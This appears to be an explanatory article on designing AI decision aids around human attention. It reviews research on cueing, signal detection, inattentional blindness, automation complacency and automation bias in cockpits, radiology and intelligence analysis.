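# Designing AI decision support for human attention and operator limits

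## What a decision aid does and what human attention can take in

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a cue, an alert, an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Pilots, radiologists and intelligence analysts all use such systems, and researchers call the person using the aid the operator. Much of the research on decision aids belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its central question is whether the operator and the aid together reach good decisions. That depends on the algorithm's accuracy, but also on where the operator looks, how much they have time to check, and how much weight they give the machine's output against their own judgement.

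### What an aid can offer

Decision aids differ in how much work they leave to the operator. A cue is a mark, arrow, box or sound that directs attention to a place where the system has found something. An alert announces that something has happened and may or may not give its location. A probability shows how likely something is and leaves the operator to decide whether that is high enough to act on. A recommended action leaves the least to the operator because it specifies what to do.

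| | Cockpit | Radiology reading room | Intelligence cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | A symbol on the head-up display frames another aircraft | A ring marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram | A box surrounds a vehicle in a satellite image |
| Alert | A chime and a light signal low oil pressure | A flag moves a scan with a possible brain bleed up the queue | A message reports that a watched ship has switched off its transponder |
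| Probability | A forecast gives a 30% chance of fog at the destination | A score gives the likelihood that a nodule is cancer | A figure gives the chance that two photographs show the same launcher |
| Recommended action | The collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb | The software advises a repeat scan in three months | A planning tool proposes sending a drone over a particular site |

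When an aid gives a cue, the operator still has to judge the marked spot and search everywhere else. When it recommends an action, an operator who wants to check the recommendation has to work out the reasons for it.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a typical cue. On a particularly busy day, a radiologist read a 44-year-old woman's screening mammogram as normal. Software then marked a faint asymmetry with tiny calcium deposits in the right breast, visible in only one view. The mark made a reader more likely to look at that area of the unchanged image.

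### How much a person can see and search

The eye picks up fine detail only in a small patch at the centre of gaze. Poletti (2023), in *An eye for detail*, puts its width at one degree of visual angle, which Poletti et al. (2017) liken to an index fingernail at arm's length. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* uses a looser definition and gives two degrees. Sharpness falls off gradually from the centre, so the patch's border is partly a matter of convention. To compensate for the patch's small size, the eyes jump about three times a second, taking in almost nothing useful during each jump. The pauses between jumps, called fixations, each last roughly a quarter of a second.

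In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) showed radiologists a chest CT scan, a stack of 66 X-ray slices through the body, each spanning about 15 degrees of the viewer's visual field. By a rough calculation, if each fixation covers a one-degree patch, viewing every part of one slice would take nearly 300 fixations. At three fixations a second, the whole stack would take nearly two hours.

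Nobody reads scans that way or needs to, because people can detect many things slightly off-centre. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) call the area in which a viewer can do the task the useful field of view. For faint lung nodules, one group put its radius at 3.5 degrees, which would cut the time calculated above to about two minutes. Another group flashed chest films for 300 milliseconds, about one fixation, and found that detection fell by half when the nodule lay five degrees from the centre of gaze. The size of the field depends on the target and its surroundings, so any claim that a reader "covered" some percentage of an image assumes a field size. Experts also deliberately skip much of an image. In one study that Wu and Wolfe cite, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that tissue contained 75% of the nodules.

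Recognising things is another bottleneck. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) starts from laboratory tasks in which people look for a target among varying numbers of distractors. When the target clearly differs from its surroundings, extra distractors add almost no time. When the target is the letter group TLT among other small clusters of Ts and Ls, people have to look directly at each cluster, and each one adds 250 to 350 milliseconds if there is no target. If there is a target, each cluster adds about half as much time, because people find it halfway through the search on average.

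People therefore search a complex image roughly item by item. In Wolfe's model, attention selects a new item about 20 times a second, but recognising each one takes more than 150 milliseconds, so several are being processed at once. Knowledge also guides the search: someone who knows that the target is purple can ignore everything green. *Medium versus difficult visual search* contrasts such item-based models with rival models based on fixations. *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* argues for combining the two, having found that the number of items still governed search times in displays that viewers could mostly take in with fewer than three fixations. Under either approach, clutter slows the search. In Wolfe's model, people stop searching when a signal builds up past a threshold, which shifts with feedback on earlier searches.

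People are also poor at reporting where they have looked. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which viewers studied a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. An operator may therefore sincerely report having checked a whole image when they have not.

### Looking without noticing

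Eye-tracking of clinicians searching chest X-rays for nodules, which Wu and Wolfe also review, suggests that people can miss things they have looked at. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In another 25%, they landed on it briefly and moved on. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at it for a long time or repeatedly but did not report it.

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while paying attention to another task. In a famous demonstration, people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2013 study by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe that tested for the effect in radiology. Twenty-four radiologists searched five sets of CT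 images for lung nodules, and the last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 (83%) missed it, as did all 25 people without medical training. More than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it.

Radiologists can also miss abnormalities that, unlike a gorilla, they are trained to find. Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three (66%) did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Those who missed the mass had as many years of experience as those who caught it, and were about as good at finding nodules.

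A separate group of 30 radiologists viewed the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities to tick, and only one missed the mass. The list included "breast mass", so the 3% miss rate is probably lower than it would be with a completely open brief. Still, the result shows that the mass was easy to see for someone with a reason to look for it, and that the first group's misses came from their narrow task.

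### Signal detection theory

To describe such failures precisely, we need to treat people's ability to tell targets from non-targets separately from their readiness to report a target. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, provides a way to do this. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with a foggy street at night. You hear what might be footsteps and see what might be an outline. Your brain combines these hints into a single strength of evidence that someone is there. That strength varies from night to night, even when the facts are the same. Over many nights, the values form two bell curves, one for nights when nobody is there and another, with a higher average, for nights when somebody is.

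The two curves overlap, so evidence in the overlap could have come from either situation, and no rule for answering can avoid every error. The observer can only pick a criterion, the strength of evidence at which to start saying "yes". Each answer is then a hit (yes, and someone is there), a miss (no, but someone is), a false alarm (yes, but nobody is) or a correct rejection (no, and nobody is).

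Take an invented case. An analyst checks 1,000 satellite images, of which 100 contain a hidden missile launcher.

| | Analyst reports a launcher | Analyst reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher present | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| No launcher | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections | 900 |

The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is 80/100 = 0.80. The false-alarm rate is 90/900 = 0.10, and specificity, the share of launcher-free images that the analyst correctly leaves alone, is 0.90. To get from these rates to the two curves, convert each into standard deviations with the z function from statistics: z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28. Then, assuming that both curves have the same spread:

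- d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12
- c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22

The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves and measures how well the analyst tells launchers from everything else. The second number gives the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is zero at the midpoint, positive when the analyst wants stronger evidence before reporting a launcher, and negative when the analyst accepts weaker evidence.

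Now suppose a superior warns the analyst that missing a launcher would be a disaster. The analyst reports more freely and ends up with 93 hits and 233 false alarms. The same formulas again give a d′ of 2.12, but c is now −0.41. The analyst can tell images with launchers from images without them as well as before and has only moved the criterion, but the share of correct answers has dropped from 89% to 76%. Answering "nothing" for all 1,000 images without opening them would have scored 90%, which is a good reason to distrust percent correct when targets are rare.

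The best criterion depends on the base rate (how common targets are) and on how harmful each kind of error is. In Landy's account, an ideal observer says "yes" when the evidence favours a target by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the odds against a target, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. If one image in ten contains a launcher, the odds are nine to one against. If both errors are equally harmful, the ideal analyst with a d′ of 2.12 should say "yes" only when the evidence favours a launcher by more than nine to one, and would catch only about half the launchers. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the two factors cancel, the criterion moves to the midpoint and the analyst catches about 86%. For airport baggage screeners and radiologists, targets are rare, which raises the best criterion, but misses are terrible, which lowers it.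 Landy adds that people seem ill-equipped to find the best criterion when the base rate is far from even.

The theory also complicates the gorilla result. "Did you notice anything unusual?" is a yes/no question, so the answer also depends on a criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments on about 25,000 people that measured this criterion, partly by asking the question of some people who had been shown nothing unusual. In one experiment, 71% of those shown an extra object said yes, compared with 7% of those shown none. This gives a c of 0.45, a clear bias towards answering "no". In another, people who denied noticing a red line had to guess which side it had appeared on, and 63.6% guessed correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

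Some people who count as blind to an object have still registered something about it. The effect is modest and holds for the group, not for any given person. A radiologist who partly registers a mass but doesn't report it has still missed it. But the effect suggests that a specific follow-up question could recover some of what people leave out when answering an open one.

### Errors with an aid, and the design problem

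Decision aids introduce errors of their own. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when the software puts no box on the launcher and the analyst moves to the next image. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong output, as when the software boxes a fuel truck and the analyst reports it as a launcher. Researchers treat both as signs of automation bias, the habit of giving an aid's output more weight than its reliability warrants instead of searching and checking for oneself.

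Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. An analyst who ignores the software after seeing it mislabel one truck may be showing aversion, if the software is right more often than the analyst. A single overruled recommendation doesn't prove aversion, since even a good aid is sometimes wrong and the operator is sometimes right to overrule it. Simple remedies are risky because a campaign to make operators trust the aid more could correct aversion but produce commission errors.

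An accurate algorithm can still lead to poor decisions, because its output changes what the person looks at and checks. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a small camera to a target inside a model cadaver. Some saw only the camera picture, while others also saw an overlay that outlined hidden structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The group with the overlay navigated more accurately. The model also contained two things nobody had mentioned to the participants, a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Of the 17 participants without the overlay, 12 noticed at least one of them, compared with 1 of the 15 who had it.

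These numbers are small, and Hults and colleagues point out that the original paper did not specify which of its four questions determined who had "noticed". Later studies do not all agree. In one, surgeons watched a video of an operation with or without an overlay, and the overlay made no real difference to what they noticed. Extra work did make a difference. Only 3 of the 39 surgeons who had to count instrument movements spotted a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. A possible explanation, suggested in the video study, is that the earlier overlay may have done harm because it took effort to use, since surgeons had to keep a tracked probe in the camera's line of sight. If so, two aids with the same algorithm and accuracy could lead to quite different decisions, depending on how much work each one adds.

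## How machine cues direct attention and what they hide

The surgeons who steered with an overlay navigated more accurately but noticed less. Aviation researchers have reported similar trade-offs since at least 1980. A cue helps people find what it marks but can make them worse at finding everything else. The size of each effect depends on how the cue looks, how often it is right, and whether anything important is of a type the software cannot recognise.

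### What a cue does, step by step

The first effect of a box around part of a satellite image is to draw the eye. A highlight at the location itself pulls attention there almost automatically, whereas the viewer has to interpret a dot on a small corner map before knowing where to look. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* that a highlight only works if it is already in view. For a target off to one side, the viewer needs another cue, such as an arrow.

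The cue then shortens the search. When people check similar-looking objects one at a time, Warden and colleagues approximate the average search time as:

ST = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of non-target objects, T is the time it takes to inspect one and reject it, and a is the time spent confirming the target and responding. On average the search ends halfway through, which is why we divide by two. A perfect cue leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T.

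*Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) measured how much search time people saved with cues that were always right. People wore a headset that overlaid computer graphics on a real room and looked for one of 32 models made of toy blocks. They took 10.2 seconds on average without a cue, 9.2 with a picture of the target, 6.7 with a small map that highlighted its position, and 4.9 with an arrow pointing at it. Knowing where to look evidently helped much more than knowing what to look for. The researchers later calculated that people needed about 0.3 seconds to inspect each object and 4.6 seconds to confirm and respond. If so, no pointer could have saved much more time than the arrow did.

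People also treat a mark as evidence of a target, so they may accept weaker evidence of their own before reporting one there. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 observers viewed radar images that each contained a mobile missile launcher. On some images, four boxes showed where software had detected possible targets. On average, the boxes made observers more confident but no faster or more accurate, and did not change their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). But observers did best when most of the boxes were on vehicles, and when all four were false alarms, they did worse than with no boxes.

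Finally, the cue can lead an operator to stop searching too early. Someone who finds a launcher inside the box may feel that the job is done and move to the next image. Something similar happens to radiologists even without software. After finding one abnormality, they are more likely to miss a second. Operators can also miss things because they focus on the cued spot, or on the display's symbols, for too long, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. Counting missed targets alone doesn't show whether an operator stopped early or tunnelled.

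### The SEEV model

In the early 2000s, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a model of where pilots and drivers look. Its name, SEEV, comes from four influences on whether a person looks at a given area: its salience (how much it stands out), the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, the expectancy of finding something there, and the value of whatever might be found. In its usual form, the model is a weighted sum:

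P(A) = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

P(A) is the tendency to look at area A. The capital letters are ratings of the four influences, and the lower-case letters are their weights. Effort has a minus sign because people look less often at places that are harder to reach. Some versions multiply expectancy and value instead of adding them, on the reasoning that even an important dial needs to be checked only rarely if it never changes.

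In an invented example, an analyst searches for a missile launcher on a screen with three areas: a road, a wood and a message panel. Each influence has a rating from 0 to 4, and every weight is 1. Dividing each area's score by the total gives a rough share of the analyst's looks.

| Area | Before the cue (S − EF + EX + V) | Share | After a box appears on the road | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 42% | 3 − 1 + 4 + 3 = 9 | 60% |
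| Wood | 1 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 42% | 1 − 1 + 1 + 3 = 4 | 27% |
| Message panel | 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 = 2 | 17% | 1 − 2 + 1 + 2 = 2 | 13% |

The box makes the road stand out and raises the analyst's expectation of finding something there. It also lowers the analyst's expectation of finding anything in the wood, because the analyst assumes the software checked it and found nothing, though a launcher there would be just as dangerous as before. Even without that assumption, the wood's share of the analyst's looks would fall from 42% to 31%, because the road now takes more of them.

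If we multiply expectancy and value, the wood's share falls much further, from 46% to 17%. The result depends heavily on which form we choose, so anyone using the model for a real display has to fit it to eye-tracking data. SEEV in this form also predicts only where people look, and people can look straight at something without noticing it, as the radiologists did with the gorilla.

### Tanks, soldiers and a nuclear device

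The best-known evidence that cues hide things comes from military research on helmet-mounted displays, see-through screens that add symbols to the wearer's view. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) simulated one in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls. Eight military and eight civilian participants looked for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines while watching a bar on the display and pressing a button whenever it passed a marker. An arrow, which was always accurate, pointed to every tank and half of the mines but to none of the soldiers. It turned into an aiming mark once the target was in view.

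On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device. The arrow never pointed to it, but it stood out from the background more than the other targets did and was always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. In SEEV terms, the device had high salience and high value and took little effort to reach from the nearby target, but its expectancy was low.

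The mines show the arrow's benefit most clearly, since people searched for the same object with and without it. The arrow made them much faster but no more accurate, because they found nearly all the mines either way. But it made them more likely to miss the nuclear device, which they found on 72% of trials when it was near an uncued soldier and on only 53% when it was near a cued tank.

Some of this increase may come from how the trials ended. The display went dark once participants reported an object, and because the arrow took them to the tank quickly, they had less time to come across the device. The response times fit this explanation, since people who reported the device next to a tank did so slightly faster than they usually reported tanks. They may have either spotted the device on the way or reported the tank and lost their chance. Tanks also look different from soldiers, so the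 arrow wasn't the only difference between the two kinds of trial.

I don't think that makes the result an artefact of the laboratory, though.

Many real tasks end the same way, as when a radiologist signs off a scan or an analyst reports what the software marked and moves to the next image.

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens then varied how often the cue was right. Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either 100% or 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were right 75% of the time. Yeh and Wickens's earlier conference paper, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (2000), apparently on the same experiment, reports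 that people found more of the unexpected targets next to a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

Making a cue less accurate would be a poor way to reduce tunnelling, because people would also lose much of the cue's benefit. More worryingly, as an algorithm improves, its users have better reasons to follow it and fewer reasons to keep searching, so they may become worse at finding things it was not built to detect.

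### Head-up displays and unexpected events

Symbols can hide things even when they don't point at anything. A head-up display is a glass plate in front of the pilot that reflects flight data into the forward view, so the pilot can read speed and altitude without looking down. In *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention* (Long, 1994), 32 pilots flew instrument approaches in a simulator with the same symbols shown either head-up or lower down. The optical distance was the same in both positions, so refocusing could not explain any difference.

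The pilots generally held their flight path better with the symbols head-up, and they switched sooner from the instruments to the view outside. But they were slower to react to an unexpected intrusion on the runway. Each pilot faced only one such event, because a second would no longer have been a surprise, so experiments of this kind are inherently small.

The same display can help pilots who expect something outside. In the second experiment of *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays* (Wickens and Ververs, 1998), pilots in simulated cruise flight watched for other aircraft, which appeared repeatedly. They detected both these aircraft and new flight instructions on the display better when the display was head-up than when it was lower down. So the overlay's location can't be the whole problem. It saves eye movements, which helps people detect events they are watching for, but they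 can also look through the symbols at a rare event and fail to take it in.

Wickens and Ververs also mention an accident in which a military pilot failed to see a barrier on a runway. Investigators thought the display's excessive brightness and overload of symbols had probably held the pilot's attention, and they listed the display as a contributing factor.

### When the cue is wrong

The arrows in the tank experiment were always right. To test the effect of wrong cues, Warden and colleagues showed 56 people a target before each trial and asked them to find it among 48 objects around a room. As in the 2022 experiment, people searched either unaided or with an arrow, a small map or a picture of the target. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other.

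The arrow and the map again beat the picture, both overall and when the cue was right. On the rare trials when the cue was wrong, the ranking changed, because people were most likely to follow the most effective cue without carefully examining the object. This may be partly because people using the arrow or the map had to compare the object with their memory of the target, whereas the picture stayed in view and made checking easy. Warden and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which soldiers used cues that were 85% reliable. An arrow in a helmet display worked better than a handheld display when the cue was right, and worse when it marked a false target.

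The more persuasive cue is therefore worth using only if it is right often enough. In an invented example, people shown an arrow choose correctly on 98% of trials when the cue is right and 30% when it is wrong. With a plainer cue, they score 90% and 60%. If the cue is right 83% of the time, people do better with the arrow, choosing correctly on 86% of all trials against 85%. If it is right 75% of the time, they do better with the plainer cue, at 82.5% against 81%. The two cues give equal results when they are right about 79% of the time, but that threshold matters only if all errors are equally harmful. If following a wrong arrow means firing on a civilian truck, the arrow needs to be far more reliable.

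Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, tested both wrong cues and unexpected targets in three experiments, one on a wide desktop screen, one with an augmented-reality headset and one in a moving virtual scene. People searched for a routine target that sometimes had a cue and a rarer, high-priority target that never did. Cues made the search more efficient in all three experiments, but people tended to follow wrong cues blindly. There was only a trend towards more misses of the high-priority target. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that wrong cues are dangerous than that cues cause tunnelling.

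### Where radiologists look when software marks the image

Eye-tracking can show how a cue changes the search itself. Two recent studies of radiologists did this and seem to disagree.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which twelve breast-screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a commercial AI system. The system marked suspicious regions and scored each from 1 to 100.

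| | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time until first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

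The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random cancer-free one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The radiologists improved by this measure. They also spent about a second longer on the lesions and examined about a seventh less of the breast.

The smaller coverage matters when the AI fails to mark a cancer, because the cancer then lies in tissue that readers now look at less. Gommers and colleagues call the search more efficient, which is reasonable when the AI is right. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a trade-press report, Jeremy Wolfe notes that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, so the skipped tissue was probably healthy most of the time. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological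 Society of North America, Gommers warns that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers. The team is now testing whether to show the marks immediately or only on request.

The chest X-ray study found the opposite pattern of coverage. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers placed boxes on the images to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without the box and spent 1.3 seconds longer looking at it in total. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

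Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly. But all three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so practice or fatigue could account for some of the difference. The gaze analysis also included only images on which the box was right, so it doesn't show how people search when the software misses something.

The two coverage figures also measure different things. Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each fixation, whereas Matsumoto and colleagues counted everything near the path of the gaze, including parts the eye only jumped across. A longer reading produces a longer path, which raises their figure even if the reader inspects nothing new.

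Matsumoto and colleagues do report accuracy for every type of image. The d′ values below are calculated from their figures using the formula in the previous section. The last column, derived from their totals, covers the 24 nodules that had no box on them.

| Radiologist | Sensitivity, without → with boxes | Specificity | d′ | Unmarked nodules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% → 80.8% | 95.0% → 76.7% | 2.10 → 1.60 | 14 → 17 |
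| 2 | 79.2% → 80.8% | 63.3% → 81.7% | 1.15 → 1.77 | 16 → 2 |
| 3 | 60.0% → 79.2% | 96.7% → 86.7% | 2.09 → 1.92 | 11 → 13 |

Radiologists 1 and 3 caught more nodules with the boxes but also raised more false alarms. Their d′ went down, so they had become readier to report a nodule without getting better at recognising one. Of their 17 additional false alarms, 14 were on healthy images with no box, so wrong boxes explain little of the increase. The boxes may have made them more suspicious in general, or they may have been more cautious about reporting nodules in the first session. These explanations can't be separated because the order of the sessions was fixed.

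Radiologist 2, by contrast, agreed with the boxes on about 95% of the images and ended up with almost the same sensitivity and specificity as the boxes. This was an improvement overall, since the boxes performed better than the reader did alone. But of the 24 nodules the boxes didn't mark, Radiologist 2 found 16 without the boxes and only 2 with them. This is only one reader, who was unusually quick in both sessions, but averaging the results of all three readers would hide both the benefit and the harm.

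### Design choices

A designer first has to decide how precisely the cue should point. An exact pointer saves the most time when it is right, but it makes people more likely to skip checking. If the software can locate a target only roughly, a rough cue can still be worth showing. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a helmet display with a handheld one and found that, with few other symbols on the display, the helmet display helped people find cued targets however precise the cue was. It did not help them find uncued targets.

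Rough and exact cues can also work together. In Warden's headset experiment, people did best with two cues, one for the general direction and one for the exact location. A headset shows graphics in only part of the wearer's view, so the first cue showed people which way to turn and the second showed them where to look once they had turned. The pair also made people slightly more likely to follow a wrong cue, so it suits wide scenes better than a single screen where everything is visible.

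Clutter also makes targets harder to detect. When Yeh, Merlo and colleagues added irrelevant information to the helmet display, people became worse at finding targets with it than with the handheld display, and the gap grew with the amount of information they had to inspect. Wickens and Ververs found that extra symbols slowed or prevented detection in both head-up and head-down positions. Dimming the extra symbols made them interfere less with detecting aircraft outside, which is a simple remedy when pilots need the information only occasionally.

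Moving the symbols out of the way is less reliable. In the 2022 headset experiment, people were 2.2 seconds faster when a picture of the target was in the centre of the view than when it was 15 degrees below. Position made no clear difference for the arrow or the map.

False marks also clutter the image. See and colleagues describe a 1986 radar study in which operators picked the right target 67% of the time, both without software and with software that produced three false alarms per image. Their accuracy was 90% with one false alarm per image and 93% with none.

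Marks can also stay fixed on the screen or move with the scene, so that an aiming mark remains on the tank as the wearer's head turns. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested both. People found the nuclear device somewhat more often with marks that moved with the scene, but the difference was statistically clear only when the device was next to a soldier. The arrow never pointed to soldiers, so a more exact arrow can't be the reason. The researchers suggest that a compass scale drawn along the real horizon helped people see the symbols and the terrain as one scene.

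Those marks made people slower and less accurate at telling friendly targets from enemy ones, which they did by checking which way the target faced. A mark drawn on top of a target can cover the detail the operator needs. In a later experiment by the same group, a handheld display further reduced how often people missed unexpected targets, but it made them look down. A thin outline or a mark beside the target might avoid some of this trade-off, though these experiments didn't test either.

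The hardest choice concerns targets the software cannot recognise. Yeh and colleagues told participants that the nuclear device mattered most and made it easier to see than anything else, but people still missed nearly half of the devices next to cued tanks. Telling operators to stay alert is unlikely to be enough, because in SEEV terms it raises the value of these targets but operators still have a low expectancy of seeing them.

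Designers can raise expectancy by listing what the software does not look for, much as the tick-list helped radiologists see the breast mass. They can also keep the case open after the operator deals with a cued target, so that the search for everything else remains a separate task. Cueing experiments provide little direct evidence for either measure, but both are easy to test by hiding a few uncued targets next to cued ones and counting how many of the uncued targets people find.

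## Why people miss what the aid misses and accept its mistakes

A cue can change a search within seconds, and over weeks or months operators can also lose the habit of checking a reliable aid. This is called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Researchers used to study it separately from automation bias, which they saw mainly as a flaw in how people make decisions. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap. In both cases, people withdraw attention from the information that would reveal the aid's mistakes.

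### How checking fades

At first, an operator compares the aid's output with the raw data, such as the gauges behind a warning light or the unmarked part of a scan. Because the aid is nearly always right, these checks rarely find an error. The operator has other work to do and begins to skip some checks. Usually nothing bad happens, because skipping a check does harm only if the aid is wrong on that case. The operator concludes that the skipped checks weren't needed and skips more.

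An invented example shows how little feedback people can get on the mistakes they let through. An analyst reviews 50 satellite images a day with software that is wrong on one image in 200. Checking an image always reveals any mistake, but only one in ten of the mistakes that slip through ever comes to light. If the analyst checks half the images, a mistake slips through about every eight working days, but the analyst hears of one only about every 80. If the analyst stops checking altogether, they still hear of a mistake only about every 40 working days, while they notice the time saved every day.

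Discovering a mistake can break the loop for a while, because the operator trusts the aid less and goes back to checking. The loop is therefore most dangerous where feedback is slow. For example, a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for a year or two, if ever.

People sometimes follow a wrong recommendation even after checking it. Some look at the contradicting data without taking it in, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla. Others take it in but give it too little weight, which is closer to the older idea that the error is a flaw in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey keep that idea and add a role for attention.

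Researchers have found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Expertise only helps people interpret the evidence they look at. Experts may also have used the aid for more hours and seen it work in nearly all of them. This suggests why simple practice doesn't cure complacency. Unless the aid fails during practice, each session gives people another reason to stop checking.

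### Experiments in simulated cockpits

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

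After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability had become much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. They caught about 33% of them, compared with 82% for people whose routine's reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines were poor, so a good track record can't be the whole explanation. Consistent performance, even when mediocre, seems to have let people's attention drift to steering and fuel. When monitoring was their only task, people were very good at catching the missed malfunctions, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

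Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who divides attention sensibly between several jobs will look at a reliable monitor only now and then, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, researchers need a record of how often people checked and a standard for how often they should have, and detection rates alone provide neither. But it is hard to see why a sensible person would watch a routine that always misses nearly half the malfunctions less closely than one that misses that many only half the time.

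Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured omission and commission errors separately in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Some had an aid that announced problems and recommended responses, and others worked without one. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it facing the same events. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about two-thirds of the time.

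The comparison with the unaided group makes this strong evidence. The missed events were easy to notice for someone watching the gauges, so the omission errors can't be explained by the events being hard to detect.

*Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator, because students in a laboratory have little at stake and no professional habits to protect them from error. The pilots missed roughly half of the failures that occurred without warning, such as the automation loading the wrong altitude. The simulator also gave a false engine-fire message while the engine's other indications stayed normal. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down, although pilots said afterwards that such a message alone would not be enough to confirm a fire.

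About two-thirds of these pilots also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that was not there. They may have looked at the instruments and seen what they expected, or they may have formed the false memory later.

### Wrong suggestions in medicine

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

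| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as worse than it was.

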